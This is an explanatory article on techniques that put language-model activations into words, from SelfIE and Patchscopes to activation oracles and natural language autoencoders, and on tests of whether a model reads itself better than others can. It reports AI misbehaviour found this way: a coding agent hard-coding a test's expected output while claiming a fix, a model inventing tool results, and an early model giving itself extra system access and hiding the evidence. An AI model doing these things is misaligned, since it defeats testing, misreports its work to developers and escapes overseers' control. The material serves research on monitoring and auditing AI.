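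In the last experiment, the patch changed a model's answer instead of producing a description. The queries needed two steps, such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic". A model may know that Microsoft created Visual Basic and know who runs Microsoft, yet fail to combine the two facts. The researchers took the activation at the end of the query, which should by then stand for Microsoft, and inserted it just before the words "the company". In effect, the model then processed "The current CEO of Microsoft". Vicuna 13B answered 50 per cent of the queries correctly with the patch. It got 19.57 per cent right when it continued the text without the patch, and 35.71 per cent with *chain of thought*, in which the prompt tells the model to think step by step.

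The comparison favors the patch. A query counted as solved if any pair of source and insertion layers worked, which allows 1,600 attempts in a 40-layer model. The chain-of-thought version had one attempt and 20 tokens, which is hardly enough to write out a step. There were also only 46 queries, and the chain-of-thought score doesn't correspond to a whole number of them, so it may have been scored on a different set. Patchscopes presents the result as a proof of concept and says that the two methods are not directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that an activation can contain the answer to the first step in a form the model can use, even when the model fails to use it unaided.

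### How SelfIE works

SelfIE prompts a chat model to summarise a passage, but puts an activation where the passage would be. Chen and colleagues mainly used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an 80-layer model from Meta, as both target and explainer.

The prompt for the second run, called the interpretation prompt, has a user turn containing only a placeholder token repeated five times. The model's turn opens with a *prefill*, text that someone else puts there as if the model had written it. Here the prefill is "Sure, I'll summarize your message:", which naturally continues with a summary. At layer 3, the program overwrites all five placeholder positions with the saved activation, and it does this again for every token the model generates.

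An activation saved from layer 60 can be inserted at layer 3. Chen and colleagues expected vectors from different layers to share roughly one format, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. They tested different insertion layers and found that inserting below layer 20 generally gave more accurate readings. Inserting too late may leave too few layers to carry the information to the position where the model writes its answer.

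One example in SelfIE shows why such a method could be useful. LLaMA was given a trolley problem, a dilemma about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. It said yes when it had to answer in one word, but its answer changed when it was also asked for its reasons, so asking for an explanation couldn't reveal why it had said yes. Readings from the one-word run suggested that it was going along with majority opinion. In another example, a string of exclamation marks helped get harmful instructions out of the model, and the readings described urgency and then a user in crisis. These explanations are plausible, but the examples include no independent check on them.

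Chen and colleagues ran such a check with TextWorld, a program that generates text-based games. Each of the 3,400 test items describes rooms, objects and actions, with a question about the state of one object, such as whether a wooden door is open or closed. For the door, they took the activation at its last mention, named the door in the interpretation prompt, and told the model to choose between the two states. The readings were correct in 60 to 80 per cent of cases, more often for activations from later layers. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well.

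Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering 60 to 80 per cent of the information about the objects' states. That is generous, because guessing would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 60 per cent is only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfection, and 80 per cent is three fifths. The prompt also supplied the object and both possible answers. It is much harder to produce an open-ended reading like "hard-code the expected output", and the TextWorld result doesn't measure how well the method does that.

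Smaller versions of LLaMA did worse on the test, largely because they more often failed to follow instructions. The version with 7 billion weights gave neither of the two permitted answers in 27.17 per cent of cases, compared with 3.84 per cent for the largest version. When Chen and colleagues excluded these responses, the small models were about as accurate as the large one. An explainer's output can therefore omit information that is in the activation.

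### The relevancy score

Once a language model has started a sentence, it will usually finish it, whether or not it has anything to go on. Chen and colleagues give the example of the reading "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have contained all of that, or only Mount Everest, with the rest following because such words often do. They therefore give each token $t_j$ of a reading a *relevancy score*:

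$$r_j = P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j}, h) - P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j})$$

Here $I$ is the interpretation prompt, $t_{<j}$ is the part of the reading that comes before the token, and $h$ is the inserted activation. The first term is the token's probability with the activation inserted, and the second is its probability with the placeholder left unchanged. A score near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write the token without the activation.

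Suppose the colleague's reading of the agent had been the slightly longer "hard-code the expected output to save time". The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity each row treats a word or part of a word as one token.

| Token | With the activation | With the placeholder | Relevancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard- | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| code | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| the | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
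| expected | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| output | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| to | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| save | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| time | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

After "hard-code the", the model would write "expected" with probability 0.45 with the activation and 0.08 without it, so the word's score is 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37. The words "to save time" score close to zero, and they are the part of the reading that answers Anscombe's question "Why?". Without the scores, the colleague might have told the developer that the agent was in a hurry, when the explainer had only added those words to complete the sentence.

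Low and high scores can both be misleading. "Code" and "output" are part of the reading's content, but they score low because the words before them already make them predictable. A high score shows only that a word depends on having this activation instead of a meaningless placeholder. Even during an honest repair, traces of the test in the activation might have raised the probability of "expected" just as much.

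### What the explainer has to go on

In both methods, the second run receives only a single activation from the first, without the developer's request, the function or the test. Ghandeharioun and colleagues regard this as useful because any information from the source prompt that appears in the reading must have come through the patch. But it also severely restricts the explainer, which works from one activation, while the agent can draw on its activations at every earlier position when it writes its message.

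The prompt also doesn't indicate where the activation came from. SelfIE presents it as a user's message, and the entity-description prompt presents it as the next name on a list. Even when the explainer and target are copies of the same model, nothing in the prompt identifies the activation as the model's own state.

The experimenter's choice of prompt also affects which description the model gives. From the same activation, one prompt might elicit "21", a second "editing a function" and a third "hard-code the expected output". All three could be accurate, just as the man at the pump is both moving his arm and poisoning the inhabitants. But only the third would alert the developer to the problem, and the colleague has to ask the right sort of question to get it.

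The first run has to compute an activation before anyone can copy it, and copying it changes nothing in that run. The reading therefore comes after the state it describes and is accurate only if it matches that state, like the detective's list of what the shopper bought. But the colleague saved the activation before the agent wrote the new line, so in principle the agent could receive the reading in time to affect what it does next.

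Finally, a reading can include information that comes from the explainer's weights rather than the activation. For example, the layer 5 reading of "Alexander the Great" adds that he was the first to rule the whole known world. The activation may have only identified Alexander, and the explainer's weights may have supplied the rest. Ghandeharioun and colleagues accept this point and claim only that the information can be decoded from the activation with the help of the computation that follows the patch.

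Such additions do more harm when the explainer's general knowledge conflicts with the particular case. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models process phrases about objects in unusual colours, such as purple broccoli, then patched the activation for "broccoli" into a question about whether "x" is green or purple. The models tended to answer "green". Across four models, readings were on average 18.84 per cent less faithful for objects with a strongly expected colour than for objects without one. Similarly, an explainer that strongly associates requests for repairs with repairs could read the coding agent's activation as "fixing the function", which is the same mistake the agent's own message makes.

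Gong and colleagues reduce the problem with a subtraction much like the one in the relevancy score. They run the question a second time with the plain word "broccoli" in place of the patch, so that the model can answer only from its general associations. Call the original question $T$ and this version $T^*$, and let $l(y \mid T)$ be the model's raw score for the next token $y$ before it converts the scores into probabilities. The corrected probabilities are

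$$p(y \mid T) = \text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\, l(y \mid T) - \alpha\, l(y \mid T^*)\right]$$

where softmax is the standard conversion from scores to probabilities and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The relevancy score grades the words of a finished reading, whereas this method changes which words the model chooses in the first place. It improved faithfulness by up to 33 per cent in relative terms. However, it requires the experimenter to know which word the activation belongs to and what associations that word has, which is easier for broccoli than for a plan.

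### Untrained readings since 2024

Later work has found untrained readings to be fragile. Researchers usually have to change an inserted activation's length, by multiplying it by some number, before the explainer can interpret it, and the right number differs from one activation to the next. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a *feature*, a direction among a model's activations that another tool has isolated because it seems to stand for one thing. The feature responds to code that handles events such as mouse clicks. At three different scales, the untrained readings described a small hill, a device that detects events and a formal meeting. All three were fluent, so a reader who didn't already know the answer couldn't have told that two of them were useless. Barez and colleagues suggest that this happens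 because a patched activation can put the explainer into a state unlike any that occurred in its training, and important parts of the content may then get lost or distorted.

Explainers with some training do better, though how much better depends on the task. In one of Pepper and colleagues' tests, untrained readings identified the topic of a prompt about 1 per cent of the time, against more than 90 per cent with a small trained component. Another test used 500 questions with an unstated middle step. To give the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*, for example, the model has to get from the book to Plato to Athens. When the researchers generated readings at every layer and token, the middle step appeared in at least one reading for 56.4 per cent of the questions without training and 91.0 per cent with it. But among the questions where both methods succeeded, only 0.38 per cent of the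 untrained readings contained the middle step, so someone who didn't know what to look for could easily have missed it.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a trained explainer outscored SelfIE by a margin that depended on the scoring method. When a judge compared readings of features with reference descriptions, SelfIE scored 40.1 out of 100 and the trained explainer 76.2. When the researchers instead scored readings by how well they predicted which words a feature responds to, SelfIE scored 36.4 and the explainer 45.1. For whole activations, which are closer to what the colleague read, the scores were 43.3 and 49.7. Each SelfIE score is the best from five scales, so it is an upper bound on what SelfIE would achieve in practice.

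Researchers now use untrained readings mainly as a baseline for trained explainers and as a tool they can apply to a new model immediately. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), for example, uses the token-identity prompt to find out what a model learned from fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The researchers subtract the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned one, scale the average difference and patch it in at the question mark. The resulting tokens give clues to the subject of the fine-tuning.

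A reading in words also doesn't show whether the state it describes had any effect. To test that, an experimenter needs an activation that represents the words and can be removed or replaced, which neither Patchscopes nor SelfIE provides. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) have the model propose candidate phrases, then compute an activation for each and compare it with the original activation. They gave a model two similar puzzles, one of them self-contradictory, and it answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. For the contradictory puzzle, their method returned a phrase about a contradiction between the statements, although the model's answer had not mentioned one. In separate tests, replacing the activation for one concept with that for another shifted the models' answers towards those that fit the new concept.

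## Training models to put activations into words

Models that haven't been trained to explain activations do badly at it, partly because they never saw an activation in place of a word during training. Fine-tuning them on activations paired with correct descriptions could help, but nobody has such pairs. People can't look at an activation's several thousand numbers and write down what they mean, as they can when labeling a photograph.

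Researchers therefore need a substitute for the correct description. They have used facts about the text the target model was processing, the results of experiments on the target model, and another model's success at rebuilding the activation from the description alone. The choice matters because an explainer learns to produce whatever its training rewards, and that may not be an accurate description of the activation.

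### Questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained an explainer model to answer open-ended questions about a target model's activations. To get questions with known answers, they gave the target an instruction and asked about the instruction's effects. For example, a system prompt, the text a developer puts before a conversation, might tell the target to act like a pirate. A user then asks for a recipe, and the researchers save the target's activations from part of the conversation. The explainer receives these activations without the text, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Another language model, which has seen the instruction, writes the correct answer, and training makes the explainer more likely to give it.

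Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on a wider mixture of tasks, hoping that they would learn to answer questions unlike any in their training. They call such an explainer an *activation oracle*. The mixture has about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about system prompts, from Pan and colleagues' data
- yes-or-no questions built from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true
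- requests for the tokens, up to 20 of them, that came before or after the activations

Predicting nearby tokens needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like from any text. When Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples, training on a mixture that included this task gave better results on most tests than training without it.

Activation oracles also avoid the trial and error over scale that untrained methods require. SelfIE overwrites the activation at a placeholder token. Karvonen and colleagues instead add the target's activation to what is already there, after adjusting its length:

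$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the explainer's own activation at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the activation from the target model, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The added vector always has the same length as $h_i$.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that concealed information. For a game called Taboo, they used 20 copies of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never processed activations from a fine-tuned model, and the secret word appeared nowhere in the text. When asked for the word directly, the oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Another model followed encoded instructions without ever stating them openly. On this test, the oracle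 scored 59 per cent and the best earlier internal method 52 per cent, but prompting the model in clever ways worked better than either.

A harder test used models fine-tuned on the biographies of 100 invented people. The experimenters gave a model only the words "My name is" and a name, then asked the oracle for a fact about that person, such as their favourite food. Oracles for three open models answered about 14 per cent of these questions correctly, against about 5 per cent for untrained explainers. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 per cent. The scores are low, but the answers were not in the text, so the oracles must have extracted some of them from the activations.

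### Why an oracle's answer is hard to trust

An activation oracle usually gives an answer whether or not it has grounds for one. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrongly, because it was never trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles with a simple recipe and found that small changes in the wording of a question raised or lowered scores by 10 per cent. When asked to explain the target model's answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one of their oracles invented a story about making a brand name memorable.

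Other answers are too vague to be wrong. For example, "The model is working through a problem" would be true of the working-days agent whether it was repairing the function or cheating. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes part of this problem to the training data and replaces Pan and colleagues' questions with a new set. It also trains the oracle on text that the target model wrote and supplies activations from several layers and positions, but describes these changes as only a partial fix.

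The most awkward problem in testing an oracle is *text inversion*. An oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. The token-prediction task trains this skill. In the working-days case, an oracle might recover the test's expected value and the beginning of the new line, and correctly conclude that the agent is hard-coding, but the colleague could have learned this by reading the transcript. Testers can control for this by changing the earlier text while keeping the nearby words the same, and oracles have often failed to detect the difference.

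An oracle can also draw conclusions that the target model never drew. Anthropic's summary of the oracle research describes a model that has noticed several things about a user without connecting them. An oracle trained to guess users' backgrounds might connect them and report that the model believes the user is Irish. Similarly, an oracle might infer a plan to cheat from traces of the test in the coding agent's activation, even if the agent had not formed one. Training on questions and answers would reward the oracle for such conclusions whenever they were right about the text.

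### Answers from experiments on the target model

Li and colleagues took their correct answers from other interpretability tools instead. If $q$ is a question about a target model $\mathcal{M}$, let $T(\mathcal{M}, q)$ be the answer that such a tool produces. They train the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{E}} = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}(T(\mathcal{M}, q) \mid q)\right]$$

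where $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the probability that the explainer gives to the tool's answer and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over questions. An explainer that gives this answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that question, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Everything then depends on how the tool arrives at its answer, which differs for the three types of question that Li and colleagues ask.

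**What does a feature represent?** A program runs the target model on many texts and records how strongly the activation at each token points in the feature's direction, $v$. Call this strength $a_v$. A second model, the simulator, receives a candidate description such as "city names" and predicts the strength at each token, $\hat{a}$. The best description is the one whose predictions correlate most closely with the recorded values:

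$$E^{*} = \arg\max_{E}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n(a_v, \hat{a}_E)$$

Here $E^{*}$ is the best description, used as the tool's answer, $N$ is the number of texts, and $\rho_n$ is the correlation, across the tokens of text $n$, between the recorded strengths and those the simulator predicts from description $E$. Li and colleagues trained the explainer on descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature labels. On features held out of training, the explainer's descriptions scored slightly higher with the simulator than the Neuronpedia labels, which scored 43.3. The labels contain mistakes, so the training targets were only estimates, but the explainer apparently learned the general pattern without copying all of the mistakes.

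An explainer model can be trained to predict how patching would change a target model's output. For example, the target model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The experimenters then run it on "Rome is the capital of" and copy activations from one token and a block of layers into the Paris run. The explainer has to predict, without running the experiment, whether the output changes and to what. With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, as both target and explainer, the explainer got the whole answer right 64.0 per cent of the time with training and 5.0 per cent without it.

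**Which parts of the input matter?** Li and colleagues add "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, run the target with and without the hint, and record its answers. The explainer must predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 8.9 to 83.4 per cent. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the questions were chosen so that the answer changed in about half.

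The experiments on patching and hints come closer to what the developer in the working-days case would want to know, because they concern causes. An explainer trained on coding runs might predict whether the agent would still have written "return 21" if it had not seen the test. If it predicted not, the developer would have good evidence that the line came from the test and not from an attempt to count working days. But Li and colleagues worked with one-word completions and multiple-choice answers, which are much simpler than a coding agent's plan. The answers they counted as correct also record only what the target model does when someone changes its input or activations, not what it takes itself to be doing.

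Li and colleagues point out that their explainers do not strictly explain themselves. Each explainer starts as a copy of the target model or as a different model, which makes a worse explainer. Fine-tuning then changes the explainer's weights but not the target's, so a trained copy describes the model as it was before fine-tuning.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, needs no answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the target model, which they call the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Each round of training has three steps:

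1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with an activation $h$ in the place of one token. It writes a description $z$, usually four or five short pieces of text.
2. The reconstructor reads $z$, without seeing $h$, and produces a vector of the same size. This copy of the model stops at the layer that $h$ came from.
3. A program measures the squared distance between the two vectors and adjusts both copies to reduce it.

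The objective is to minimise the average distance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A description scores well if the reconstructor gets close to the original activation from it.

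This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, or even to be about the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first fine-tuned both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. They had asked Claude to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text broke off. A penalty for drifting too far from this starting point then helped keep the descriptions readable. When an NLA reading sounds like a report of a model's thoughts, it does so partly because its style comes from another model's guesses about what those thoughts would be.

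To measure success, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

A system that always returned the average activation, $\bar{h}$, would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The score was between 0.3 and 0.4 after the initial fine-tuning and between 0.6 and 0.8 after full training.

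Over the same training, the readings became more informative on five tests in which the researchers knew what the activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83 to 86 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6's NLA on one classification test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that NLAs are needed.

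Stronger evidence of their usefulness comes from audits, in which researchers look for the causes of a model's bad behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The readings mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. An activation oracle would have helped only if someone had thought to ask it about Russian. An unprompted reading is also better evidence than the answer to a leading question, because the question can suggest the answer.

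NLAs have also revealed suspicions that a model did not state. On 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA readings from more than 5 per cent of the transcripts indicated that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. On 7 of those 10, the model never said so.

In the experiment most like the working-days case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the readings. The researchers then edited a reading to say that even numbers were penalised, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activation at a single token. The model began to give odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had a smaller effect. The behaviour was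 fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. Still, this kind of edit can be used to test a reading. If changing the reading's content changes the action in the expected way, the state it describes probably has something to do with the action.

### What a good reconstruction guarantees

The reconstructor's only input is the description, so a close reconstruction shows that the description carries a good deal of information about the activation. But a description can carry enough information to identify an activation and still contain false claims about it.

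*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds early evidence of this gap in work by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Given a description, Chalnev's system picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) develops the point into a general objection. In its example, a reading describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be all the reconstructor needs to locate the state. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score, and a false claim about the state's purpose would not lower it. If the claim does affect the reconstruction,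 it is rewarded for bringing the reconstructed vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

A reading of the coding agent could have the same structure: "A date function whose only test expects 21; the model intends to hard-code the answer." The first half might be enough to rebuild most of the activation. The score would then give the colleague little reason to believe the second half, which describes what the agent is doing.

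Editing a reading from "rewarded" to "penalised" changed what Opus 4.6 did, which might suggest that words about the model's reasons matter. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can pick out a state that affects the choice. But they think the state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since the same edit could have shifted any of these. They also note that the evidence came from changing the model and watching what it did, not from the reconstruction score. Their argument seems right, and it shows that a high score can't guarantee that a reading is correct about a model's purposes, though it doesn't show that NLA readings are usually false.

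The score is somewhat related to whether claims are true, at least for claims researchers can check. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. This difference was too noisy to verify any particular claim, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that didn't. Nobody has been able to run the same check on claims about the model's thinking, because there is no text to compare them with.

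Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 claim by claim. The test replaces a single claim $c$ in a reading $z$ with a false alternative and measures how far the reconstruction score $\tilde{r}$ drops:

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

The readings scored 0.84 on Dingeto's scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference when Dingeto changed them. In the working-days case, this would be like changing "the test expects 21" to "the test expects 34" and getting almost the same activation back. The true share is probably higher, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Still, a probe was about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject,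 so the verbalizer probably made up many details that were not in the activation.

Dingeto also found that the two halves of an NLA can develop a private code. In small models trained on artificial stories, where the truth about every activation was known, the verbalizer regularly used false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. An independently trained reconstructor got little from this wording, though it could still use the true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing readings, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and found only small losses. These results count against a code hidden in the exact wording, but the checks could miss a code made of false claims, because a false claim stays false when paraphrased.

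### Later versions and their use in audits

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that readings can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly during training. Every score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the readings became less informative about the method behind a mathematical answer and about when a passage was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace facts useful to an auditor with facts more useful to the reconstructor. In the extreme case, a verbalizer could score very well on reconstruction by repeating the original text word for word.

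In one of their tests, they asked Qwen3-8B when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. For almost every way of phrasing the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA readings of its own activations at four to eight points in the text than from the text itself. The activations evidently contained information that Qwen could not report unaided but could use once a trained copy had put it into words. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a more capable model might gain less from such readings. The information was also about a text rather than anything the model was doing.

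Bazzani and Mossing tested more directly whether a reading of a model's activations can reveal its reasons. They showed Qwen 30 questions in which a black square marked the right answer, then one in which it marked a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they used a reading to judge whether the square had misled it, then checked that judgment by removing the square. Neither longer training nor improved NLAs raised the score. Bazzani and Mossing think that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better training would not enable an explainer to recover that information.

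The readings were better at revealing when Qwen had made something up. When a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, Qwen sometimes invented a result without admitting it, and readings from the invented passage included "mock license records". Scores on this test varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing could not use them to compare NLAs.

They also tried rewarding truth directly. Another model judged the claims in each reading against the text, and the verbalizer received a higher reward for true claims and a lower one for false claims. Using this reward in a short final phase of training made the readings substantially more accurate. Using it for longer made them vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is rarely false. The judge could only check claims about the text, so the reward did not directly cover claims about what the model was thinking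 or intending.

To remedy this, Dingeto changed the target model. Small components added during training had to predict chosen facts from the model's activations, which made the model more likely to keep those facts available. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, verbalizers stated the facts correctly 44 to 46 per cent of the time, but almost never did so for a version without the added components.

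An NLA can also keep working after its target model changes slightly. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of their target models, and the reconstructions became noticeably worse only for the largest model. NLA descriptions of the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's revealed the secret word in most cases.

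Auditors now commonly use NLAs before a model's release, according to Bazzani and Mossing. During the training of Opus 4.8, readings helped Anthropic's researchers find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself greater access to a computer system and then removed the evidence, which the readings described as an attempt to avoid detection. A reading takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to produce one for every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors have to choose where to look, and they treat what they find as a hypothesis to check by other means.

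### Matching a state that is already fixed

Training on questions and answers rewards answers that match facts about a text or an instruction, training on experiments rewards descriptions that match the results of an intervention, and training NLAs rewards descriptions that let a reconstructor recover the activation. But in all three, the activation is already fixed, so when a description doesn't fit it, training changes only the explainer.

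Li and colleagues suggest, but did not try, training in the other direction by fine-tuning a model so that its behaviour comes to match the explanations it gives. This might be worth doing even when those explanations are inaccurate at first. Dingeto did change the target model, but to make its activations carry facts about the text rather than to make them agree with what an explainer had written.

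Suppose an explainer in training writes "fixing the function" about the activation just before "return 21". It will get a poor score and become less likely to write those words about similar activations, but the agent will still hard-code the answer.

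## Whether a model can explain itself better than another model can

The colleague in the working-days case used a second copy of the agent's own model as the explainer, which may have been unnecessary. If a different developer's model could learn to describe the same activation equally well, an agent reading its own activations would have no better tool for doing so than anyone else who had them.

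### Privileged access and its test

People can usually describe their own thoughts better than those around them can. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2025) gives the example of Alice, who sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother. She knows what is on her mind, while her classmates would have to guess. A model has *privileged access* if it can describe its own states or behaviour better than other models given the same evidence.

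The words "given the same evidence" rule out cheap successes. A model that correctly names the company that made it may be repeating its training data, and any other model could learn the fact from the same place. Binder and colleagues therefore train two models on the same examples of how the first one behaves, then ask both of them new questions about it. If $\text{Acc}(E \to T)$ is the accuracy of explainer $E$ on questions about target $T$, the first model's advantage is

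$$\text{Acc}(M_1 \to M_1) - \text{Acc}(M_2 \to M_1)$$

Here $M_1$ is *self-trained* and $M_2$ is *cross-trained*. A positive difference suggests that $M_1$ used something besides the examples. But $M_1$ could simply be better at the task, so researchers repeat the experiment with the roles swapped. If each model describes itself better than the other model describes it, a general difference in ability can't explain both results. The choice of $M_2$ still matters, because a model that easily beats an unrelated model may only tie with a closely related one.

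### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues first ran this test in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. They asked a model about the answer it would give in a hypothetical situation. For example, if someone asked it to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", what would be the second character of its response? If the model would write "Togo", the correct answer is "o". They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical and just continue the list. The model had to reply without first reasoning in writing.

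Each model was trained on 30,000 such examples from six kinds of task and tested on six other kinds. Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted them correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent when predicting its own answers, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent when predicting GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off after about 10,000 examples. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

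In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its responses had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so it had not merely memorised facts about its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked what the second character of its answer would be might first work out internally that it would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", then pick out the "u". This would explain why predictions change along with behaviour, since the model uses the same machinery for both. It would also explain why the models failed at some tasks, such as predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, which would take a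 long simulation.

If this is right, the advantage is real but has an ordinary explanation. A person can find out how they would answer a quiz question by trying to answer it, without examining their own mind. A friend who has studied their past answers can't do quite the same thing.

### Siblings do as well

Belinda Li and colleagues, who trained explainers on the results of interpretability experiments, applied the test to a model's internal states. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They trained several explainers to describe features of the same target, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the judge's score for descriptions of new features and the simulator's score for descriptions of whole activations, which the explainers were not trained on.

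| Explainer | Similarity of its activations to the target's | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | identical | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuned to follow instructions | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned first | – | 63.9 | 12.6 |
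| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training (SelfIE) | identical | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The hypothesis holds against Qwen3-8B. The target leads by about six points on features and by far more on whole activations, where Qwen with training does worse than the target without any. But the two sibling models describe the target's features as well as the target does, with differences among the three scores within the margin of error. When Belinda Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the target scored 43.5 and its instruction-tuned sibling 57.1. They think the sibling's extra skill at following instructions outweighed any small mismatch between the two models' activations. On features, then, being from the same family matters more than being the same model.

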